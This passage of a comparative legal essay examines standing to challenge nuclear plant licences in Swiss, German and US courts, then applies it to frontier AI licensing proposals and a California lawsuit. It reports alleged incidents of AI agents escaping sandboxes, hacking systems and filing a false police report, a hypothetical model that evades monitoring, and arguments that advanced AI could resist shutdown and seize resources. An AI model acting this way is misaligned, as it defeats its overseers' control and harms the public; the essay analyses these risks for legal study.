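The judges took the risk of an actio popularis seriously, but thought they could avoid it by limiting standing according to where people live. Residents of zone 1, which covers a radius of three to five kilometres around a plant, have a special closeness to the danger that other people do not. The judges left open whether residents of zone 2 could also complain. They repeated a warning from an earlier case, about a field trial of genetically modified wheat, against limiting standing too narrowly for new technologies whose dangers are hard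 to estimate.

In other cases, the Swiss courts had also not treated a large number of affected people as much of an obstacle to objections. *Standing of residents in spent fuel transport permit proceedings*, a page from the legal research service Omnilex, quotes the Federal Court's explanation that when a project will almost certainly cause noise, dust or other nuisances, each affected person may object, however many there are. The court gave the example of people living under an airport's flight paths.

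The 2014 ruling gave the two residents only a right to an answer from the inspectorate, but when the dispute returned to the Federal Administrative Court, they won in part. According to 1815.ch's local news report *AKW Mühleberg*, the court allowed mobile pumps in principle but found that BKW had not explained their exact role. No independent body had checked the model calculations behind their use. A reservoir meant to supply emergency cooling water held enough for only an hour and a half, and it also supplied drinking water. These were gaps in the proof that the rules required, so the court did not have to decide how likely the flood was.

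BKW shut Mühleberg down in December 2019. It had made that choice itself, and no court ordered it.

### Earthquakes at Beznau

The Beznau dispute also began with a safety check after Fukushima. In July 2012 the inspectorate accepted the operator's proof that the plant could withstand an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. It applied a radiation dose limit of 100 millisieverts for people living nearby. The residents argued that the limit was 1 millisievert and cited calculated doses of up to 78 millisieverts. If they were right, the law required the plant to shut down immediately until the operator had improved it.

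The disagreement came from badly drafted rules. The dose limit was 1 millisievert for accidents with a frequency between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per year, and 100 millisieverts for those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The earthquake had a frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000, so it was unclear which limit applied. A judge could therefore settle the question by interpreting the regulation, without modeling an earthquake.

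The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the residents in January 2019 and ordered them to pay the operator 60,000 francs. The Federal Court (Bundesgericht) decided their appeal on 25 March 2021 in *2C_206/2019*. It readily accepted their right to sue because most of them lived in zone 1. The inspectorate pointed out that the operator had since made extensive improvements and had to submit new analyses. The judges replied that, as far as the file showed, the inspectorate had not yet received or checked those analyses, so it still mattered whether the old proof was adequate.

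The residents won in part. The Federal Court held, in a passage that Omnilex quotes, that 100 millisieverts was the right limit for the 10,000-year earthquake. But the inspectorate must also demand proof for more frequent events where appropriate, according to Omnilex's summary in its commentary on the Act. An earthquake slightly more frequent than the 10,000-year one would fall under the stricter limit. The operator did not have to close the plant.

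The case also shows how a government can limit the effect of a legal victory by changing the rules. New rules came into force on 1 February 2019, ten days after the lower court's judgment. They expressly set the limit at 100 millisieverts for the 10,000-year event and applied the limit of 1 millisievert to an event expected once in 1,000 years. The Federal Court judged the 2012 decision by the old rules, but held that any further proof would have to meet the new ones. It declined to consider the residents' complaints that the rules had changed during the lawsuit.

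### Germany and the risk that everyone must bear

In its 2014 ruling, the Swiss Federal Court relied partly on two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The first, of 8 August 1978, concerned a reactor under construction at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farmer living nearby had challenged its first construction licence. The administrative court hearing his case doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional and referred that question to the Constitutional Court.

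The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that the state has a duty to protect life and health, and that a nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one triggers this duty. The authorities may license a reactor only if, by the current state of science and technology, they can practically rule out such damage. But nobody can exclude every danger with absolute certainty, and a legislature required to do so would have to ban most technology. All citizens must bear the uncertainties that lie beyond the limit of what the judges called "practical reason." German lawyers call these uncertainties the residual risk.

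A German court asks whether the state has taken the precautions that current knowledge requires, rather than whether an accident is imminent, as under the danger test. It treats any remaining danger as residual. Two neighbours who face the same tiny probability of an accident could therefore get different rulings in Germany if only one of their plants has a known, avoidable weakness.

The second decision, of 20 December 1979, concerned a plant at Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine. A local woman complained that the courts had let construction continue while her lawsuit against the licence was pending. The Constitutional Court considered her complaint even though no accident had happened. It dismissed the complaint, but held that the duty to protect life extends to the licensing procedure. Authorities may violate neighbours' fundamental rights if they ignore procedural rules that exist to protect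 them.

People who live near a German nuclear plant can sue because of how the courts read the Atomic Energy Act. In general, a person can challenge a permit given to someone else only under a rule that protects them individually as well as the public. The courts treat the Act's requirement of precautions against damage as such a rule. A neighbour must explain how a missing precaution could endanger them, but does not have to show that an accident is imminent.

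The Federal Administrative Court limited judges' role in such cases in 1985, when it upheld a licence for a plant at Wyhl. It held that the government is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, and that judges should check whether it did so carefully and without arbitrariness but should not substitute their own assessment.

Despite this restraint, neighbours eventually stopped the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant in court. The builders had moved the reactor because of earthquake concerns, and the authorities had granted the first licence for a layout they knew would not be built. The Federal Administrative Court annulled that licence in 1988, after the plant had operated for about a year. A replacement licence failed in 1998 because the authorities had not properly assessed the earthquake risk, and the plant never ran again. Both rulings rested on faults in the licensing, so the judges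 did not have to predict an earthquake.

### The United States and harm that is certainly impending

Under the United States Constitution, federal courts decide only actual disputes. A plaintiff must have suffered, or be facing, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. This requirement, called standing, resembles the Convention's victim status, but it applies even when Congress has passed a law allowing people to sue.

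In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear stations challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at 560 million dollars, arguing that it would leave victims without full compensation. Although their complaint was about a future accident, the Supreme Court based their standing on the plants' normal operation, which would warm nearby lakes they used and release small amounts of radiation. The law was a cause of these effects because the companies would probably not have built the plants without the cap. The Court expressly left open whether the possibility of an accident, or present fear of one, would have been enough for standing. It then upheld the cap.

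The Beznau II residents' remark about radiation in normal operation counted against them in Strasbourg, but in *Duke Power* a similar fact helped residents get into court. A weakness of the American approach is that it relied partly on warm lake water, which had little to do with what the plaintiffs feared. Justice Stevens, who agreed only with the result, thought the case depended on too delicate a chain of contingencies.

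The Supreme Court was much stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was likely to intercept their calls to people abroad. By five votes to four, the Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that a reasonable likelihood was not enough. The interception the plaintiffs feared depended on a series of decisions by officials and judges that might never be made. The plaintiffs also could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending.

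The "certainly impending" test sounds even stricter than the danger test, though the Court added in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. A year later it repeated the two phrases as alternatives. It remains unclear how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington had accepted a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, because an environmental group had almost half a million members, two to four of whom would probably get the disease. As with the Swiss climate association, that reasoning works only for harms spread across many people.

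In *Klass*, the surveillance case on which Judge Pettiti relied, the European Court had been more generous than the Supreme Court, but its test for nuclear danger was about as strict as the Supreme Court's.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to grant a hearing to anyone whose interest a licensing decision may affect. For reactor licences, the commission generally presumes that people living within 50 miles have such an interest. They must still raise a specific technical or legal objection that the commission's rules allow. A party that loses can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court held that courts must be at their most deferential when the commission makes scientific predictions within its own field.

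### What the three systems have in common

A statute that protects neighbours matters in all three countries, but it doesn't explain the Strasbourg result, because the old Swiss Act also gave the residents a right, as the Court accepted in 1997. Two things changed in Switzerland: judges could now hear the case, and the Federal Court did not require the residents to prove an imminent danger before relying on the right.

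The systems differ most in how likely a claimant must show harm to be at the outset. In Switzerland, living in zone 1 is enough. A German neighbour must plausibly explain what precaution is missing. The American regulator first considers how far away the person lives, using a radius at least ten times that of zone 1. Only someone who goes directly to a US federal court over a feared accident faces a test like the one in Strasbourg, and *Duke Power* suggests that some present effect would be a better basis for the claim.

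Swiss, German and American courts differ little on the merits, since judges in all three countries leave most scientific questions to the regulator or the government. This deference makes it easier to let neighbours sue, because a hearing seldom lets a judge decide whether the country should have nuclear power. It also means neighbours rarely win by arguing that a plant is too dangerous. In the Swiss and German cases, they did better when they showed that a required proof had a gap, that a regulation had been misread or that the authorities had failed to assess a risk.

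The five dissenters of 2000 were therefore mostly right that national courts could handle these cases. Swiss judges distinguished neighbours from the general public using a map the authorities had already drawn. Far fewer people objected to the new Mühleberg licence than to the old one. Judge Foighel's distinction between nuclear policy and compliance with a licensing law also worked in practice, since the Federal Court made roughly the same one in 2013.

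The Federal Administrative Court's 2012 judgment is the best evidence on the other side. The judges misread two expert documents and set a deadline that would in practice have closed the plant for a time, because the ministry could not have decided on a new application in time. A higher court corrected them on appeal in about a year. But it did so largely by telling judges to trust the inspectorate, so residents who doubt the inspectorate itself have gained less than the change in the law suggests.

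The courts were also slow. The Federal Court ruled on the proof of Beznau's earthquake safety almost nine years after the inspectorate approved it in 2012. A resident facing an imminent accident would need an urgent order, and none of these rulings shows that a court would have granted one in time.

By 2013 the judges could also draw on Swiss law, which set numerical limits for radiation doses and core damage and a method for classifying accidents by frequency, and on about 500 pages that an independent inspectorate had written on Mühleberg alone. Most of the Swiss rulings consisted of checking someone's work against those rules. The rulings are much weaker evidence that a court could assess a remote catastrophe for which no regulator had set limits.

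## Frontier AI licences and who could challenge them

As of December 2026, Europe has no frontier AI licence to challenge. No member state of the Council of Europe appears to require official permission before a company trains or releases one of the most capable models. The United States doesn't either. European law instead imposes duties on developers, and frontier AI licensing exists only in proposals, most of them American.

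### Europe has duties but no permits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the EU's executive, the European Commission (a different body from the old human rights Commission), within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU executive has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

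A developer that has notified the EU of a model does not have to wait for an answer before releasing it, so there is no licensing decision to challenge before release. A complaint to Strasbourg would also be difficult because the EU executive enforces these duties and the EU is not a party to the Convention. People who thought it had let a dangerous model through would have to go to the EU's own courts in Luxembourg. Those courts normally hear a private person's challenge to a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision directly and individually concerns the challenger.

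In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and disclosure of risks. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

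Most leading developers are American, and the Convention binds only European states. If a US department licensed a model that people in Zurich feared, they could not complain about that licence in Strasbourg. They would have to complain about a decision or omission by a European state, such as a licence for a training run on its territory. Such a licence is plausible, since Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris.

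A state's failure to regulate frontier AI would be hard to challenge under Article 6, which protects only rights that domestic law already recognises. If the state has no law on frontier AI, its residents have few such rights to rely on in court. They might argue instead that Articles 2 and 8 oblige the state to pass such a law, but the Swiss nuclear judgments did not decide what the state's duty to protect people requires.

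### A permit scheme in Congress

The American proposal closest to Swiss nuclear licensing is the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules under which that development could resume.

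According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first definition, a court might have to decide whether some models already on sale are illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

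For other advanced systems, the department would issue permits. A developer would have to give the department complete access to its data centres and other infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The head of the department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changes. Accounts of the bill differ slightly on when a developer would need approval, which would matter to anyone who fears the training itself. Wilkins describes a permit for any work on advanced AI, whereas Roll Call describes a plan that companies submit before development and a final approval before public release.

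Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary lists no right for citizens to enforce the Act. A company denied a permit could presumably challenge the department's decision in court, as companies can with other agency decisions. A citizen who thought the department had granted a permit too easily could also try to sue, but would first have to meet the strict federal rules on standing.

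The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won the November elections, and Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027. President Trump, who opposes such controls, could veto it.

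### Registration and emergency orders

The main bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), relies on inspection and emergency powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text.

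Under Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large developer would have to file a statement with the Department of Commerce and pay a fee before building or running such a model. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, address, owners and contacts, and the department would not assess the model before accepting the statement.

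The bill would have the government license verification organisations rather than AI developers. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire one of these organisations. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. In Switzerland, an inspectorate checked each reactor against safety rules before the government licensed it, whereas an American developer would choose its own verifier and carry on working while the verifier checked its precautions.

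Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

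The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes when the risk exists, not when the harm will occur. Read literally, this test is much easier to meet than the one in the Swiss cases. A reactor with a serious defect poses a present risk even if any accident is probably decades away. A developer could answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that the rest of section 8 is plainly about emergencies. For instance, the Secretary may skip the usual warning when the imminence of the risk leaves no time for it. The literal reading follows the definition more closely, but a judge asked to uphold the suspension of a company's most valuable product might well prefer the narrower one.

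The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a renewable final order for 90 days. A developer could get a hearing at the department within weeks, see the evidence and require the Secretary to show that it was adequate. The developer could then challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

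None of these procedures is open to people who fear the model. The federal Attorney General could sue to enforce an emergency order. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue over breaches of the transparency and reporting duties. A member of the public could send the department a confidential report about a safety incident, but the department would have to review only the reports from developers. Section 8 gives outsiders no way to apply for an order, and the Secretary "may" issue one but never has to. American courts can generally order an agency to act only where the law requires the action, so most attempts to make the Secretary issue an order would fail.

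The bill would also bar states from trying to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain certification, registration or any other approval before training or releasing a model. If it passed, California could not create its own frontier AI licence.

### Anthropic's draft and two model bills

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has circulated its own draft AI law among members of Congress. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep the models secure.

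The figures in Anthropic's draft match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the draft requires a judge's approval before any action is taken. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a judge may review the decision later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic may want a judge's approval partly because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

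The dissenting judges in the Swiss case had also wanted a judge to examine the danger before it was too late. But the judge in Anthropic's draft would protect the developer from a government that intervenes too readily, while the Swiss residents worried that their government intervened too little. AFP mentions no right for people in the residents' position to bring a case.

The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), published on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys an AI system that poses such threats, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Developers would have to get their systems tested even if the government had not found an emergency. The institute's summary of the proposal describes tests and bans but no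 lawsuits by citizens.

A separate model bill on strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July, does give citizens a right to sue. It would make a developer liable for certain catastrophic harms without proof of fault, allow class actions and prevent companies from forcing victims into arbitration. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, so the right is designed for people whom a model has already harmed. A 2023 Senate framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal similarly combined licences for AI developers with private lawsuits over harm. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but it does not help someone who wants a court to examine a licence before any harm occurs. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no functioning company to pay damages or no functioning court to award them.

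### Whom the word "imminent" restrains

In the Swiss cases, the Federal Council could impose safety conditions without finding that an accident was imminent, but residents had to show that they faced imminent danger before a judge would review its decision.

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government must find, or persuade a judge, that the risk is imminent before it can stop a model, however many people have complained. Even a careful regulator may therefore have to let a model go ahead and wait until the danger is closer. When only citizens have to show imminence, a careful regulator can still act early, and people lack protection mainly against a careless one.

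There is a reasonable case for restraining the regulator in this way, because an order to stop a model could cost its developer billions of dollars and a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act also has audits and reporting duties that apply well before any emergency. Still, an emergency power to stop a model can't replace a licence, because a licensing law requires the developer to show that it meets the conditions before it starts.

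If a European state copied these proposals, their wording would matter a great deal under Article 6. The Court found a right to protection in the Swiss Nuclear Energy Act partly because section 5 *obliged* the government to refuse or restrict a licence where people's safety required it. If a law provided only that a minister "may" issue an emergency order, a resident would have a much weaker claim to such a right. The resident could lose on the first condition of Article 6, the existence of a right in domestic law, before the Court reached the danger test.

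Suppose instead that the law required the regulator to block a model only when the danger was imminent. A resident would then have to prove imminence to win the case, so the Beznau II residents' complaint that getting a hearing was as hard as winning would lose much of its force.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

With no licence to challenge, four American nonprofits have sued the developers directly. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the Superior Court of California in San Francisco. They want an injunction that would stop the companies from developing more advanced AI. Public Citizen announced the case on 12 November 2026 in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

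The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It suits people who want to prevent a harm, because a judge can prohibit a practice that a business only "proposes" to engage in, and state courts do not have to apply the standing rules that bind federal courts. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. Four nonprofits would most naturally meet the condition this way. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such spending in *Clapper*.

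The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins by describing an injury that is mostly to the public. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' systems are already breaking the law and causing harm, and that the companies cannot reliably control them. In their main example, from July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's online platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint says the press then reported that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events.

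Some of the other incidents in the complaint sound minor by comparison. Agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data. The plaintiffs use these incidents as evidence that the companies have lost control of systems that will become more capable. The California court does not have to decide whether such incidents could make a danger "specific" in the sense of the Swiss cases.

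The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own statements as evidence of the larger danger. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper that discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, where the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Swiss residents had no comparable statements to cite and relied on critics of the plants.

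The plaintiffs did not all oppose AI development to the same degree, at least in September. Roll Call reported that when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later the Alliance joined a lawsuit to stop the leading developers. The incidents reported that autumn may have changed its view, or it may have asked the court for more than it expected to get, as plaintiffs often do.

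No ruling had been reported by early December. A judge could avoid the central question, because California courts may decline unfair competition cases that would draw them into complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators. Trechsel's objection that energy policy belongs to national politics would have more force here than in the Swiss case. The Swiss residents wanted a judge to apply a nuclear safety statute to one plant, whereas the California plaintiffs want a judge to halt the work of five companies under a general business law. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block their suit, since it would let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

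The closest Swiss equivalent to this lawsuit is the ordinary civil claim a neighbour could bring against a nuclear plant's owner. No authority has approved the companies' models, so the San Francisco court has no official decision to review or regulator's findings to defer to.

### A hypothetical European licence

Applying the Swiss judgments to AI requires imagining a European state that forbids anyone to begin a frontier training run without a licence. The regulator must refuse the licence, or attach conditions, where this is necessary to protect life. A developer that meets the statutory requirements is entitled to a licence, as a Swiss nuclear operator was. The state is more likely to be the United Kingdom or Switzerland than an EU member, because the AI Act sets uniform rules for putting models on the EU market, so a member state might have difficulty adding its own licence.

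A developer applies for a licence to train a model more capable than any it has built before. A public institute has tested the developer's previous model and found that it sometimes evaded monitoring. The institute recommends tighter security and a pause halfway through training for further tests. The regulator adopts these conditions and grants the licence.

A resident of the country and an AI safety association ask a court to review the decision. Both argue that the regulator misapplied its duty to protect life, because the developer had not shown that it could keep control of the new model during training. The resident does not live near the data centre and would be no safer living further away. The association has members throughout the country and has studied the institute's published findings. Neither asks for compensation, since no harm has occurred yet. They want the court to annul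 the licence or send the decision back to the regulator for a better assessment.

The court turns both away without examining the licence, because it finds that the licence affects them no more than anyone else, and they lose their appeals. They then apply to Strasbourg, complaining under Article 6 that no court examined the licence. Because they live or operate in the state that granted it, they avoid the jurisdictional problem that defeated people who brought climate claims against foreign governments. They would need a separate complaint under Article 2 to argue that the state failed to protect their lives by granting the licence.

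## Whether an AI catastrophe can be a personal and imminent danger

If the Court accepts that the AI licensing law gives people a right to protection, as the Swiss Nuclear Energy Act did, the hypothetical resident must still show that the licence exposes them personally to a danger that is serious, specific and, above all, imminent. If they fail, Article 6 gives them no right to a hearing, but the state may still have breached its duty under Article 2 to protect their life.

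An applicant should have little trouble showing that the danger is serious, since an event that killed a large part of humanity would be worse than any reactor accident. The other elements are harder to show, partly because evidence that supports one can weaken the case for another.

### A danger that everyone shares

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the Federal Council allowed people from zone 1 around the Beznau nuclear plant to object but turned away objectors from Austria. It reasoned that the Austrians lived too far away to face a significantly higher risk than the general population.

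Under that approach the AI resident would lose at once. A reactor accident does most harm to the people nearest the plant, but a model that escaped its developer's control might copy itself to computers anywhere. Someone living beside the data centre would be in no more danger than someone in another country. An AI catastrophe has no equivalent of zone 1, and no authority has handed out anything like the iodine tablets that set the Swiss neighbours apart.

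However, the exclusion of the Austrians is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Federal Council applied Swiss rules on who may object to a licence, and nobody from Austria was among the applicants before the Grand Chamber. The Court's own test requires a danger to the applicant "personally", which can exist even if everybody else is in equal danger.

Lumerding and Maurer made the same point in Verfassungsblog about climate claims. Relying on the legal philosopher George Letsas, they described the Court's criteria for victim status as generally non-comparative. The Court also has not, in principle, denied people victim status on the ground that a ruling for them might encourage many more claims.

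A comparative rule also has the odd consequence that a greater danger can leave people with fewer rights to challenge it. Suppose an accident at one reactor could contaminate a single valley and an accident at another could make the whole country uninhabitable. People in the valley could challenge the first reactor's licence, but nobody could challenge the second's, because everyone in the country would be equally exposed.

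The state's best defence is that voters can deal with a danger that threatens them all equally, because they all have good reason to elect a government that will control it. People who live beside a reactor may need a court, because they bear a risk for the benefit of millions of others who can outvote them. Trechsel's comparison with a decision to go to war therefore suits a danger shared by all voters better than it suited Mühleberg. But the defence is less convincing when the complaint is that the regulator ignored the law. Parliament has already set the conditions for a licence, and an election is a poor way to find out whether one developer's safety file met them.

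The Court also criticised the Beznau neighbours for alleging "a general danger in relation to all nuclear power plants" (§ 52). This objection concerned the source of the danger, whereas the Austrians' problem was how many people shared it. The resident challenging an AI licence can avoid the Court's objection by attacking one developer's failure to show that it can control one model.

The Federal Council had admitted the nuclear neighbours' objections, which counted in their favour in Strasbourg, whereas the AI resident's own courts turned the resident away. That need not defeat the resident's claim, because the Strasbourg court considered the four older women's climate claim arguable even though the Swiss Federal Court had dismissed it as an actio popularis, although the women lost on other grounds.

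Some people might be able to show that they were more exposed than others. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) most often expected a major AI accident to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If a licence let a model run part of the electricity grid, a patient on a ventilator at home would have something like a zone 1 claim. But that claim would be about one use of a model, and the hypothetical resident is worried about the model's training.

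The non-comparative reading fits the wording of the danger test better, but it is doubtful that the Court would adopt it for AI. Under that reading, if the United Kingdom granted the licence, nearly 70 million people could demand a hearing about it, and the Court has interpreted its conditions strictly when faced with a similar prospect.

### From a named defect to a named model

The Öko-Institut's 1997 report on Beznau II identified specific technical faults. Besides those in fire protection and emergency power, it criticised the emergency system meant to keep the reactor shut down until it was cold, and the control circuits, including their fail-safe mechanism and the readings they produced. It also warned that poor management could hamper the response to a serious malfunction.

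The Court held that the report did not show a serious, specific and imminent danger to the neighbours, but did not say which of these elements was missing. The neighbours did not help their case when they warned in their written argument of "a high residual risk of unforeseen scenarios" (§ 53), because a danger that nobody can foresee is hard to call specific.

A general claim that advanced AI is dangerous has the same weakness. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that a superintelligent system could develop subgoals such as avoiding shutdown, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources, because these serve almost any main goal. It might then wipe out humanity as a side effect. This mechanism does not single out any particular model. They also admit that nobody can say precisely what form the danger would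 take, which they regard as a large part of the problem.

Incidents at other companies would probably not be enough to make the danger specific. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that a developer can lose control of its systems, but the Beznau neighbours made much the same argument without success, saying that malfunctions at various nuclear plants had "turned the inherent risk into a reality" (§ 38). A developer could also answer, as the Federal Council did about Chernobyl, that the other company's system had a different design and weaker safeguards. That answer would be less persuasive if both companies trained their models in similar ways and neither could fully explain the failure.

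Incidents involving the developer's own models would be better evidence, although the Mühleberg neighbours who returned to Strasbourg listed four events at their plant and still lost. The timing of an incident also matters, because the Court considered the danger "at the relevant time", meaning when the government granted the licence. The falsified fuel data at Beznau's supplier came from a later period and did not persuade the Court, even though the neighbours said that Germany had shut down a reactor containing fuel from the same company. An AI incident after the licence was granted might therefore count only against a renewal.

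A developer's own risk report would avoid the Swiss Government's objections that the Öko-Institut took one party's side and did not know the plants well. The developer knows its model best and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But a company applying for a licence will normally conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the resident would be quoting the worrying parts of a reassuring document. The Beznau neighbours did this with the international inspectors' reports, and the Court gave more weight to the praise in them.

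The closest equivalent to a cracked reactor casing would be a failed safety evaluation of the licensed model, because it would show a specific fault in that model. In the hypothetical case, a public institute found that the developer's previous model sometimes evaded monitoring. Official experts would thus confirm the resident's main factual claim, unlike at Beznau, where they disagreed with the neighbours. The state would reply that the institute recommended conditions, which the regulator adopted, and never advised refusing the licence.

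Even with that finding, the resident could not show every step from the fault to their own death. The Öko-Institut could say that if the pressure-limiting system failed, the containment would soon fail too, and people nearby would be exposed to radiation. An evaluation in which a model evades monitoring shows how control might fail, but not how losing control would kill anyone in particular. A breach of technical standards does not supply the missing steps by itself. The Court repeated in its 2024 climate judgment that such a breach is important but does not automatically show that the applicant's rights have been affected (§ 428).

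The resident also has to rely on what the institute chooses to publish. The Court has said in environmental cases that it can be flexible about proof when only the government has the information, and it repeated this in 2024 (§ 427). It did not say this when applying the danger test, but the same reasoning would hold there.

A more basic difficulty is that the model does not yet exist when its training licence is challenged. The neighbours of Mühleberg and Beznau could point to reactors that had been running for about twenty years. A resident who challenges a training licence can only point to the previous model and argue that a more capable one will probably have the same fault. A challenge to the later decision to release the model could use much more specific evidence from tests of the model itself, but it might come too late, since the resident also fears that the model will escape during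 training.

### The yearly odds

The Swiss inspectorate put the chance of earthquake damage to the Mühleberg reactor at 5 to 10 in a million per year, or between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 over a ten-year licence. The danger to a neighbour is lower, because someone in Wileroltigen would be hurt only if the damage released radiation and the radiation reached them before they could leave or take shelter.

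The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected comparable estimates for AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

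To compare the median expert's answers with the reactor figure, we can spread each answer evenly over the years from mid-2026 to the end of the year it refers to. The last column gives the average person's minimum yearly chance of dying in such a catastrophe, which by definition kills more than one person in ten.

| AI progress and date | Chance of catastrophe by then | Average chance per year | Minimum chance of death per person per year |
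|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 2030 | 0.08% | 180 in a million | 18 in a million |
| Slow, 2050 | 1% | 410 in a million | 41 in a million |
| Slow, 2100 | 2% | 270 in a million | 27 in a million |
| Rapid, 2030 | 1% | 2,200 in a million | 220 in a million |
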